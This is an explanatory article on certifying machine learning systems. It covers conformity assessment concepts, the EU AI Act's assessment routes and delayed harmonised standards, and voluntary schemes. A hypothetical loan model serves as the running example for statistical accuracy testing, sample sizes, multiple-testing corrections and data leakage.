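# Certifying machine learning systems: robustness, fairness and duties after certification

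## What does it mean to certify a machine learning system?

Certifying a machine learning system means that a body independent of the provider examines the system, or the people and procedures behind it, and confirms in writing that what it examined meets specified requirements. The system is built around a model, which is software that gets its behaviour from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. People usually want a certificate because customers and regulators cannot easily check a model themselves. Laws such as the EU's AI Act also require some form of assessment for certain uses.

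Certification came late to machine learning. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) trace test-based software certification to the 1980s and the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book" of security criteria. They also judged that existing schemes could not be adapted to machine learning. That was a little harsh on newer efforts, because the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA had been building a catalogue of audit criteria for machine learning systems since 2019, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025). Still, adapting certification to machine learning is difficult.

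A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications based on the applicant's income, existing debts, employment and the sum requested. A decision counts as correct if the model approves someone who goes on to repay or refuses someone who would have defaulted. The bank wants a certificate that at least 90% of the model's decisions are correct.

### From requirement to certificate

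The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the vocabulary that certifiers share. ISO (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and notes that the result can also be negative. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the process as a sequence of steps.

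Somebody first states the requirement, here 90% accuracy. An assessor then gathers evidence. For the bank's model, that could mean testing (running the model on applications whose outcome the assessor knows), inspection (an expert examines the model and makes a professional judgement) or an audit (the assessor goes through records and procedures). None of these is enough for a certificate by itself. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is adequate, and someone then decides whether it shows that the model meets the requirement. The certification body issues its statement only if that decision is favourable. It then carries out surveillance, repeating some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the model no longer qualifies. ISO cautions that even a valid statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

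A certificate is only as good as the requirement behind it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, buyers want to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not help them, however good the laboratory's testing is. The bank's 90% figure has a similar gap. It combines all decisions, so it does not show which applicants bear the errors, and it counts refusing a good customer the same as approving a bad one.

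Carnahan and Phelps also separate performance standards from design standards. For a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They favour performance standards where possible because these leave manufacturers free to innovate. The bank's threshold is a performance standard, and there is little alternative for a learned model, since nobody can name a design that guarantees 90% accuracy on loan applications.

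The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. If the bank builds the model and tests it, that is a first-party assessment, even if the testing is done by a consultant working under the bank's control. A second party has a user's interest in the product. The bank would be the second party if it had bought the model from a software firm and checked it before paying. ISO also counts consumer organisations and consumer-protection regulators as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Only a third party's statement counts as certification. The provider's own statement is a declaration, which according to Carnahan and Phelps is generally used where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A model that can deny people credit does not fit the low-harm case well.

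Clients pay the fees of third-party certifiers, which raises doubts about the certifiers' independence. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which an accreditation body, often a national one, examines the certifier and attests to its competence, impartiality and consistent operation. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the international rules that such bodies enforce on certifiers who audit how organisations manage AI. Under these rules, a certifier may not sell the same client consulting on AI, data protection, information security or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. If the client wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can audit adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client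 grants access.

Accreditation bodies then evaluate one another, and no higher authority oversees them. Since 1 January 2026 they have done this within a single worldwide organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced two older ones. Some certifiers are not accredited. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO itself does not certify anyone; an "ISO-certified" company holds a certificate from another body for meeting a standard that ISO wrote.

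### Organisation, process or product

The bank could come away from all this with any of three rather different certificates.

One would concern the bank's management system, meaning the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. ISO 9001 is the familiar standard of this type for quality, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a counterpart for AI. To certify the bank against ISO/IEC 42001, auditors would look at its AI policy, its risk assessments and its procedure for assessing the impact of its AI systems. They would not have to establish that the loan model is 90% accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the certificate attests to a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, and not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular AI system. To prevent confusion on this point, the NABCB checklist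 requires the certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and forbids the client to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging.

*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the IAF, a former international association of accreditation bodies, says that customers may expect a certified organisation to provide conforming products "consistently". It also says that certification does not ensure that every product conforms, or imply that anyone has certified the product itself. A reasonable reading is that the certificate makes a decent product more likely, though nobody has stated by how much.

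A second possibility is to assess the process by which the bank developed this one model. Aviation has long worked this way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes aviation's "development assurance" standards, under which a manufacturer shows that its engineers worked with enough discipline to make dangerous errors unlikely. The worse the consequences of a failure, the stricter the level, from E up to A. The engineers who wrote these standards did not have machine learning in mind, and Delseny and colleagues report wide agreement that the standards may not fully apply to it. *AI Certification* (2021) found that AI certification programmes at the time examined development to varying degrees, but that none certified the process itself. Even a good process certificate would not show how well the model performs. A careful team can still produce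 a model that is right only 85% of the time, perhaps because application forms do not hold enough information to do better.

Product certification comes closest to what the bank is asking for. It covers a particular version of the model, tested against the 90% requirement within a stated application domain (the range of inputs and conditions for which the certificate holds). It doesn't cover how the bank arrived at that version or whether loan officers use it as intended. Product certification developed around mass-produced goods, where the concern is that a kettle from the production line may differ from the one tested in the laboratory. Copies of a model are identical, so this concern mostly doesn't apply. However, a later version may differ from the tested one, and the bank may use the tested version on applicants who differ from those in the test.

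Certifiers can combine these objects. ISO (2025) notes that audits of AI management systems can form part of broader schemes for AI products. Anisetti and colleagues describe any certification as having three parts: a property to prove, a target that should have it, and a procedure for collecting evidence. Within a single machine learning system, they would specify these parts separately for the training data, the training process and the finished model.

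They tried this on a program that detects malicious software, testing for robustness against attackers who disguise their code. The training data passed, because a search found no examples that an attacker had planted. The training process failed, because it included neither of two protective techniques that the property required. The model also failed, because it needed to catch more than 95% of the disguised samples and caught none. Anisetti and colleagues would allow a separate certificate for each part. The drawback is that, in their own example, the clean data could have earned a certificate for a detector that was useless against disguised code.

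### Why testers rely on samples

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a very simple loan model, these include a weight for each item on the application form. The model adds up the weighted items and approves any applicant whose total exceeds a cut-off. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the decisions match the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible. The past applications and their outcomes are the training data. A modern neural network can have millions of weights or more, arranged in layers, but the principle is the same. As Delseny and colleagues put it, data essentially determines how a learned component behaves, while instructions determine how classical software behaves.

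A tester can check any output of the bank's interest calculator against the formula in its specification. The loan model cannot be checked this way because there is no formula for who will repay a loan, and if the bank had one it would not need the model. The model's weights determine what it will decide about a given applicant, but reading them does not show whether the decision is right.

So testers estimate. They take applications that the developers kept out of training altogether, the test data, and count how often the model is right. Using the training data for this would flatter the model, which may have done little more than memorise those cases. Schweighofer and colleagues write the quantity that everyone would like to know, the risk of a model f, as

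R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here x is an input (an application) and y is the correct output. p(x) describes how common each sort of application is, and p(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for an applicant with those details. L is the penalty for a mistake. If L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate, and the bank's requirement becomes R ≤ 0.10. Nobody can compute R, because nobody knows either probability, so the share of errors in a sample serves as an estimate. If the model decides 920 of 1,000 test applications correctly, its estimated accuracy is 92%, but another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure.

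A trained model like the bank's normally gives the same answer to the same application every time, so Delseny and colleagues' description of learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" is easy to misread. The 92% is uncertain because it depends on which applicants happened to be in the sample. It also depends on the assumption that the test cases are independent draws from the same unchanging source as future cases.

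### When the data changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. It has two main kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and correct outputs, p(y | x), stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes.

Suppose that 900 of the bank's 1,000 test applicants were salaried and 100 self-employed, and that the model was right about 94% of the salaried (846 people) and 74% of the self-employed (74 people), giving the 920 correct decisions. The bank then advertises to small businesses, and 400 of the next 1,000 applicants are self-employed. If the model does as well as before within each group, it gets 564 plus 296 decisions right, or 86%. This is covariate shift, because the mix of applicants has changed while the model and people's chances of repaying have not.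 Accuracy is now below the requirement, as it would be whenever more than a fifth of applicants were self-employed. Shift can also raise accuracy, which would be 94% if all applicants were salaried.

Concept drift would occur if the mix of applicants stayed as it was originally, but a large local employer cut its workers' hours and some salaried people whose applications looked as good as ever began to default. If the model were then right about only 90% of salaried applicants, the number of correct predictions would fall to 884 out of 1,000, or 88.4%. The two kinds of drift often occur together, since a recession changes both who applies for loans and who repays them.

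The bank's passing score leaves three questions open. The first is whether the model can handle unusual inputs, such as an application from someone with income in a foreign currency, and manipulated ones, from an applicant who has worked out which answers tip the decision. The second is whether it treats groups fairly. The model scored 92% despite a gap of 20 percentage points between salaried and self-employed applicants, and the same score could hide a gap between women and men. The third is whether the certificate will still be accurate next year. The data may shift, and, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out, the model's behaviour can change when developers retrain it on new data. Under the rules for management systems in the NABCB checklist, the first surveillance audit may come as late as twelve months after the certification decision,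 by which time a bank that retrains every month would be on its twelfth new version.

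## Which laws and schemes ask for a certificate, and how far along are they?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before release. The bank's loan model is high-risk under the Act, but the bank would not need a certificate because the Act lets providers of such systems do the assessment themselves. If the bank wants a certificate anyway, it has to go to a voluntary scheme, and these schemes check quite different things.

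### Who assesses a high-risk system

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs third-party assessment under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed under the eight headings of Annex III. The loan model falls under the fifth, which includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. Some Annex III systems are not considered high-risk if the provider documents that they pose no significant risk, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the loan model does.

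The duty to assess a system falls on its provider, the party that puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is both. If the bank bought the model from a software firm, the firm would be the provider.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency, logging, technical documentation, data governance and risk management, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. Article 43 sets out who checks that systems meet them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

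For headings 2 to 8 of Annex III, the procedure is internal control, which is entirely a first-party assessment. The bank would verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that it developed the model as documented. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, which is the bank's own statement.

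Biometric systems, the first heading, are the exception. Unless their providers have fully applied harmonised standards or a substitute written by the Commission, they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out legally required third-party assessments. Providers that have fully applied either may choose between internal control and a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

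A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate ones itself. The certificate is valid for up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product under Annex I. A substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose) requires a new assessment before the certificate expires.

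For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI requirements.

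The bank may not always be allowed to assess itself. Article 43(6) lets the Commission bring headings 2 to 8 under notified-body assessment, in whole or in part, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control protects people's safety and rights, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

### Late standards

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show in another way that its system complies.

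Providers of biometric systems must therefore go to a notified body while harmonised standards are missing. Once the set of standards is complete, providers that follow it can do without the notified body, so in this part of the law harmonised standards can replace certificates as well as serve as a basis for them.

If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding data requirement, and the provider doesn't need to follow a standard to benefit from this. A bank that used data from its own recent applicants could rely on this presumption, at least until it began advertising to small businesses.

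The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's committees for general and electrotechnical standards, which missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts.

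By late October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on the provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. The others were still in development:

- **Bias and conformity assessment.** Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's official quality portal, includes both prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18285 on a conformity assessment framework among the unfinished drafts ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The drafts on risk management and on datasets are there too.
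- **Cybersecurity.** This draft, prEN 18282, has a date. iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, shows that it went out to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026. That was more than eight months late. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** These shared a draft in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2025), the portal's list from the previous November. The committee has since separated them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a Part 4 on accuracy, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on Part 5, robustness. That date may only reflect the split, since experts had a joint text before it.

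The July list also includes published international documents on the robustness of neural networks (the ISO/IEC 24029 series) and on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC TS 12791). Certifiers can use these in the meantime, but following them does not give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

Even the finished set of standards is unlikely to specify whether 90% accuracy is enough for the bank. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as not specific to any sector, and StandICT.eu describes the accuracy draft the same way. The bank will probably have to use its own risk assessment to set a threshold for loan decisions.

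If the standards remain late, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" in their place, which carry the same presumption. It may adopt them only if it has cited no standard on the same requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. A draft standard that is repeatedly expected soon could therefore block them for some time.

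The way the committees work is also in dispute. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in the drafting committee. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because a standard on bias will influence which differences between groups a provider has to treat as defects.

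### The July 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including the loan model, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators' two main reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. They argued that keeping the old timetable would have raised providers' costs without justification.

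The postponement can exempt some systems indefinitely. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank has no final deadline. A bank that wants to avoid the assessment therefore has a reason to launch early and make no significant design changes afterwards.

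The regulation also makes it easier to become a notified body. A certifier that wants designation under both the AI Act and an Annex I product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law has such a procedure. If it works under several of these laws, it needs to apply only once, and the AI designation then covers all of them.

Bodies already notified under product law also receive an interim power to assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers. They qualify if the authorities checked certain requirements, chiefly on independence and competence, when first notifying them. According to a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The amended Article 43(3) sets no end date for the power and only requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the power lapses after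 18 months, it will end about six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect, and would be useful mainly to manufacturers who want an early assessment.

The number of bodies designated so far is hard to establish. Member states report each designation to the Commission, but the regulation gives no total. The number was probably small in mid-2026, since the regulation lists slow national arrangements as one cause of the delay.

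A new Annex XIV lists the codes that define what a notified body may assess. Eleven codes cover AI under product laws, three cover biometric systems and eight cover types of technology. One of the technology codes, for systems that process structured data, would fit the loan model, but no code covers credit scoring as a use. A member state therefore cannot currently designate anyone to certify loan models under the Act.

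### What the voluntary schemes check

None of the voluntary schemes below gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. The table sets them beside the two statutory procedures.

| Scheme or procedure | Object | What the assessor checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | One system and the provider's quality management | All the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Provider's own declaration |
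| AI Act, notified body | The same | The same, through documentation and, if needed, tests | Certificate for up to four or five years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | AI policy, risk assessments, impact assessment procedure | Management system certificate |
| TÜV AUSTRIA Trusted AI | One machine learning system and its development | Three pillars: secure software development; functional requirements, in 13 sections; ethics and data privacy | Certificate, but not under an accredited scheme |
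| Fraunhofer assessment catalogue (Germany) | One AI application | Six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, data protection | Structured assessment that a certifier can build on |
| CertAInty (Switzerland) | One AI system | Criteria based on 38 source documents, with 95 technical methods | Scheme for certifiers to apply |

Unlike the other schemes, ISO/IEC 42001 involves an audit of the organisation. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard, but it is not a harmonised one, and the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act. It is for any organisation that provides or uses AI and wants to do so responsibly in pursuing its own objectives, while EN 18286 is for providers that must comply with the Act. A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have some of the necessary procedures in place, but it could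 not rely on the certificate to show compliance.

The TÜV AUSTRIA scheme comes closest to the bank's request for proof of 90% accuracy. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, under its functional requirements the provider defines the application domain statistically and derives minimum performance requirements from the risks. Testers then check the model on independently drawn samples. The scheme's weakness is that no accreditation body has examined it, so a customer has to trust TÜV AUSTRIA's own account of its competence.

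The Fraunhofer catalogue is broader and covers matters that an accuracy test would miss, such as whether a loan officer can overrule the model. Covering all this takes effort. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* applied the catalogue to a publicly available system and found that it gave the evaluation a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use.

CertAInty is the most explicit about technique. Its long list of methods saves assessors from searching the research literature, but two assessors who choose different methods could reach different verdicts on the same model. For the bank, the number of methods matters less than whether the scheme fixes the method and the threshold before anyone sees the results.

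### Process or product?

Practitioners mostly expect certification to be based on process, according to the studies that Fresz and colleagues summarise. Standards have appeared in an order that fits this expectation. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, the international committee had published ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for those who certify against it (ISO/IEC 42006). It had not finished its framework for schemes that assess AI systems themselves (ISO/IEC 42007) or its series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119). Europe has followed the same order, even though CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, places the AI Act within EU product safety law.

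There are good reasons for this. Auditors have decades of experience with management systems and can use much the same method for a bank as for a hospital. Process evidence also shows things that testing finished software cannot easily reveal, such as whether the bank had the right to use its training data or who approved the last update. It also stays valid when the model is retrained, while a certificate for one version is soon out of date.

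Schweighofer and colleagues make statistical tests of the finished system central to certification. They reason that developers have no specification to follow when building a learned model, so even a disciplined process is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be.

A good process includes such tests, as a defender of process certification would point out. The bank's own word is better than no evidence, but the bank has an interest in passing.

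Its staff choose the test applicants and the threshold, and they can rerun the test if they dislike the first result. An auditor can confirm that a test took place without knowing whether the result would hold on a fresh sample. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should draw the sample and run the decisive test.

The AI Act's notified-body procedure partly combines the two kinds of evidence, since the body examines quality management and can also test the system, but it doesn't cover loan models. The practitioners' expectation is best read as a forecast of what certifiers will find workable, not as evidence that a process audit can establish a performance claim. Somebody independent has to test the bank's model to establish its claim of 90% accuracy.

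## How does a certifier test whether a model performs well enough?

An independent tester has to decide which applications to try on the bank's model, what score the model needs, and whether luck could explain the result. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, require a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain. They call what this test establishes "functional trustworthiness", and compare the procedure to the randomised studies that measure whether a drug works.

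Doms and colleagues argued that the draft AI Act demanded a great deal of documentation but set no testable level of quality. Doms has a commercial interest, as the head of AI services at TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such assessments, but the statistics are standard. TÜV AUSTRIA built its audit catalogue on the same idea. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first edition, which covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The 2025 edition also turns the AI Act's obligations into test criteria.

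### Defining the application domain

Schweighofer and colleagues want the definition to describe the intended use and operating conditions. For the bank, that might be personal loans of up to €50,000 for Austrian residents who apply on its website. The definition also lists technical requirements for the inputs, such as which fields an applicant must complete, and explains how to draw a sample, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

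The sampling instructions affect what an accuracy score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. If testers pick parts at random from production, the system could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a form of stratified sampling, a system that scores 80% must be right about at least 60% of the red parts, because even a perfect score on the blue parts contributes only 50 percentage points.

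The loan model, which is 94% accurate for salaried applicants and 74% accurate for the self-employed, scores 92% on a random sample but 84% on one with equal numbers of each. Both figures are correct. The first is the share of its decisions that the bank can expect to be right while the mix of applicants stays the same. The second gives the two groups equal weight, so it may be a poor guide to the bank's overall results if few self-employed people apply. Either figure is of little use in a certificate that doesn't state the sampling method.

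Stratifying becomes difficult when several characteristics matter. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that testers then need either a very large dataset or a compromise, which often represents each characteristic accurately but not their combinations. Suppose 10% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, 40% are women and 10% are under 25, and these characteristics are unrelated. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about four young self-employed women, too few to establish how well the model performs for them.

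Loans pose a further problem because the bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Its repayment records therefore cover only approved applicants, while the model has to judge everyone who applies. To get a representative sample, the bank would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants whatever the model recommended, wait for the outcomes and absorb the losses. The calculations below assume that it has done so.

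The Fraunhofer catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asks developers to document how well their data cover the application domain, in numbers where possible. Such documentation would show, for example, that the bank had no test applicants over 60. However, a dataset can include every type of applicant but in the wrong proportions, so good coverage does not replace random sampling.

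### Setting the requirements

A minimum performance requirement is a threshold that the model must be shown to exceed, and the provider should set it before testing. Similarly, Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as quoted in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial online copy.

Nessler and colleagues would derive the threshold from a risk analysis. They write that analysts in conventional engineering usually treat the likelihood of a failure as given. For a learned model, they would treat it as a target that developers must meet and testers must check. Suppose a defaulted loan costs the bank €6,000 on average, and the bank can afford to lose €120 per application. The requirement is then that the bank wrongly approves at most 2% of applications.

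The calculation is simple because it includes only the bank's money. A wrong refusal costs the bank a little profit, but it may leave the applicant without a car and the job that depends on it. Someone has to decide how much weight to give that harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that all of performance testing involves such value judgements, including the parts that look technical.

Accuracy can be a misleading metric when one outcome is much more common than the other. One skin cancer app was advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Similarly, if 92% of the bank's applicants would repay their loans, approving everybody would be 92% accurate, which is exactly the model's score. The certifier therefore needs to combine the 90% accuracy requirement with either the limit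 on wrong approvals or a minimum for recall, which here is the share of applicants who would default that the model refuses.

A provider can combine several metrics into one score, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this makes the priorities harder for outsiders to see. I would also keep the bank's metrics separate because a combined score could improve while wrong approvals rose above 2%.

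Choosing the threshold is no easier. A bank could compare the model with the loan officers it would replace, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average person or the best one. A model that only sorts applications for officers to review could perhaps be less accurate than they are, while one that refuses people outright might have to be more accurate because its decisions may be harder to contest. Risk analysis therefore doesn't produce a single correct threshold. A certifier can still check that the bank set its threshold before the test and gave reasons that a critic could examine. Thresholds for how the model treats different groups need separate reasons.

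### Testing the 90% requirement

Suppose that the tester draws 100 applications and the model decides 94 of them correctly. This is above 90%, but a model that is not good enough could have been lucky. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole application domain. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: a ≤ 0.90 (the model does not exceed the requirement)

H₁: a > 0.90 (it does)

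This example comes from Schweighofer and colleagues, who state both hypotheses in terms of the observed accuracy. That is presumably a slip, because the tester already knows the observed accuracy is 94%.

The tester begins by assuming that the model only just falls short, with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and works out how often it would do at least this well by luck. For independent samples, the binomial distribution gives the answer:

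p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 94 to 100, ≈ 0.117

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 decisions are correct. A borderline model would get 94 or more right about 12% of the time. Testers usually accept a risk of at most 5%, called the significance level, so the model fails. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, the observed accuracy is still 94%, but p falls to 0.032 and the model passes. The result in the bank's original test, 920 correct decisions out of 1,000, would also pass, with p at about 0.018.

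A p-value of 0.032 means that a model with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least this well in 3.2% of such tests. This is easy to misread as a 3.2% chance that the model is inadequate. A failed test doesn't prove that a model is bad, since the sample may have been too small.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, NIST, makes a related distinction for tests of language models. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across that population. A certificate for the bank needs the wider measure, because future applicants will not be the ones in the sample.

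### How many samples are enough?

A test can pass an inadequate model (a type I error) or fail an adequate one (a type II error). The 5% level limits only the chance of a type I error. With 200 applications, a model needs 188 correct decisions to pass, and a model whose true accuracy is 94% passes only about 58% of the time. The bank's model could therefore be well above the requirement and still have about a 42% chance of failing.

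The binomial distribution gives the corresponding figures for other sample sizes, at the same 5% level:

| Test applications | Correct decisions needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 94% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% | 9% |
| 200 | 188 | 58% | 18% |
| 500 | 462 | 94% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 916 | Over 99% | 70% |

For a given sample size, a stricter significance level reduces type I errors but increases type II errors. A larger sample can reduce both. With 1,000 applications, the tester could lower the risk of passing a model with 90% accuracy from 5% to 1%, and a model with 94% accuracy would still pass about 99% of the time.

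Small samples are therefore mainly a problem for the provider, as long as it gets only one attempt. Schweighofer and colleagues list them among the typical mistakes that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors find. A bank that expects its model to be only slightly better than required runs a considerable risk of failing unless it plans for several thousand test cases.

Ruling out rare failures takes far larger samples. Suppose the bank also wants to show that its model approves a large loan to a fraudster in fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n trials produce no failures, the certifier can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

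After 200 trials without a failure, the bank could rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take two and a half years at 1,000 applications a month. If one trial failed, it would need about 47,000 trials in total.

Nessler and colleagues accept that this effort is often unavoidable. They allow testers to sample critical regions of the domain more heavily and adjust the calculation accordingly, if there is a strong mathematical argument for doing so. If the bank knew that these failures could occur only among the 1% of applications with an unverified employer, a limit of 1 in 10,000 overall would become 1 in 100 within that group, and 300 clean trials would be enough. This saving depends on the failures being confined to that group. If fraudsters also invent employers that pass verification,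 the 300 trials will miss those cases.

### Several tests, several chances

Each test at the 5% level gives an inadequate model up to a 5% chance of passing. Suppose the bank submits ten models, all with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and the tester uses a fresh sample for each. The chance that at least one passes is close to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The probability of at least one false pass in a series of tests is called the family-wise error rate. A bank that could choose which results to report would have a good chance of getting a certificate just by submitting enough models.

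The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. For ten tests, each model would have to pass at the 0.5% level, which keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%. However, the correction also makes good models fail more often. With five tests, each at the 1% level, a model would need 190 correct decisions out of 200 instead of 188, and one with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only 34% of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues note that the correction can become too conservative when there are many tests.

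When a single model has to meet several requirements, whether the certifier needs to control the family-wise error rate depends on what the certificate states. If the model must pass every test, no correction for multiple tests is needed, because a model that misses one requirement could be certified only by passing that test by luck. The chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are. A correction is needed if the certificate lists the requirements separately and customers rely on individual results, or if one success in several attempts is enough. Retesting a model after every update raises the same problem over a longer period.

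An all-or-nothing certificate, which requires a model to pass every test, makes good models more likely to fail. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

### Data leakage

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent of the training data. Data leakage breaks this assumption by giving the model information during development that it will not have in use.

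Schweighofer and colleagues cite a well-known 2017 case of a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the first version of the work, the developers randomly split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients therefore had images in both parts, and the model could do well by memorising features of individual patients. When the developers later put all of each patient's images in the same part, the model performed worse. Adding more images of the same patients to the validation set would not have fixed the problem.

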